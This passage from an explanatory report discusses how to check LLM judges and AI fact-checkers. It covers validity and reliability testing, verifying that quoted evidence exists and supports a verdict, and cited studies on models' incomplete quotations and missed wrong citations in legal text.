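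Two of the questions are whether the developers tested the judge for validity and whether they tested it for reliability. The cards don't prescribe particular tests or pass marks, because what counts as good enough depends on the task. A developer could therefore answer "yes" to both after three reruns and a correlation with human scores. A developer who used the combined protocol could give a more informative answer by reporting *S* and *R* with their intervals, the edits used, and the thresholds set beforehand.

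### Checking the quotations

Neither reruns nor deletions directly check whether the tool's stated evidence is real. That takes three further checks on each rationale:

1. Does the cited passage exist?
2. Does the quotation appear in it?
3. Does the quotation support the verdict?

Software can do the first two on all 1,500 outputs, but an exact comparison rejects correct quotations that differ from the source only in a curly apostrophe or the type of hyphen. Chen and colleagues lost a batch of correct human labels this way, and recommend standardizing such characters first. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives matching rules for legal text. An ellipsis allows for missing words in the middle of a quotation, and the search skips any word with a bracketed change, such as "[W]here". If any other part of the quotation isn't in the source, the whole sentence fails.

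A quotation can pass these rules and still mislead. For example, a tool could shorten "the bridge had still not opened in 1932" to "the bridge had … opened in 1932", which reverses the meaning even though every visible word matches the passage.

More often, the quotation is accurate but incomplete. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each stage.

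| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 would have scored almost perfectly if the check had stopped at the second stage. Its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, but the usual fault was quoting too little rather than making claims up. Nearly all of the quotations supported at least part of the claim, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better ones, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. An LLM judge decided what counted as full support, and although the researchers compared its decisions with people's, it could still make mistakes.

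The third check is also hard to automate in law. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) changed either the case or only the page number in real legal citations. Even with a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 18% in briefs. When models missed such errors, they had accepted the citation because the case was on the right topic. When told to check the cited page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

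For the fact-checker, a person could read one rationale from a plain run for each of the 100 claims. The reader should have all twelve passages, because a quotation can support the verdict even when another passage contradicts it.

There is little sign so far that requiring evidence also improves the verdicts. Hong and colleagues make their judge cite text for each item on its checklist, and software checks the citations. When they removed this step, agreement with human scores fell on all four of their tasks, for example from 0.708 to 0.683 on student essays. None of the drops was large compared with its margin of error, and the test used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

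If a quotation is real and is enough to support the verdict, a reader can confirm the verdict without trusting the tool, even if the model answered from memory and found the quotation afterward.
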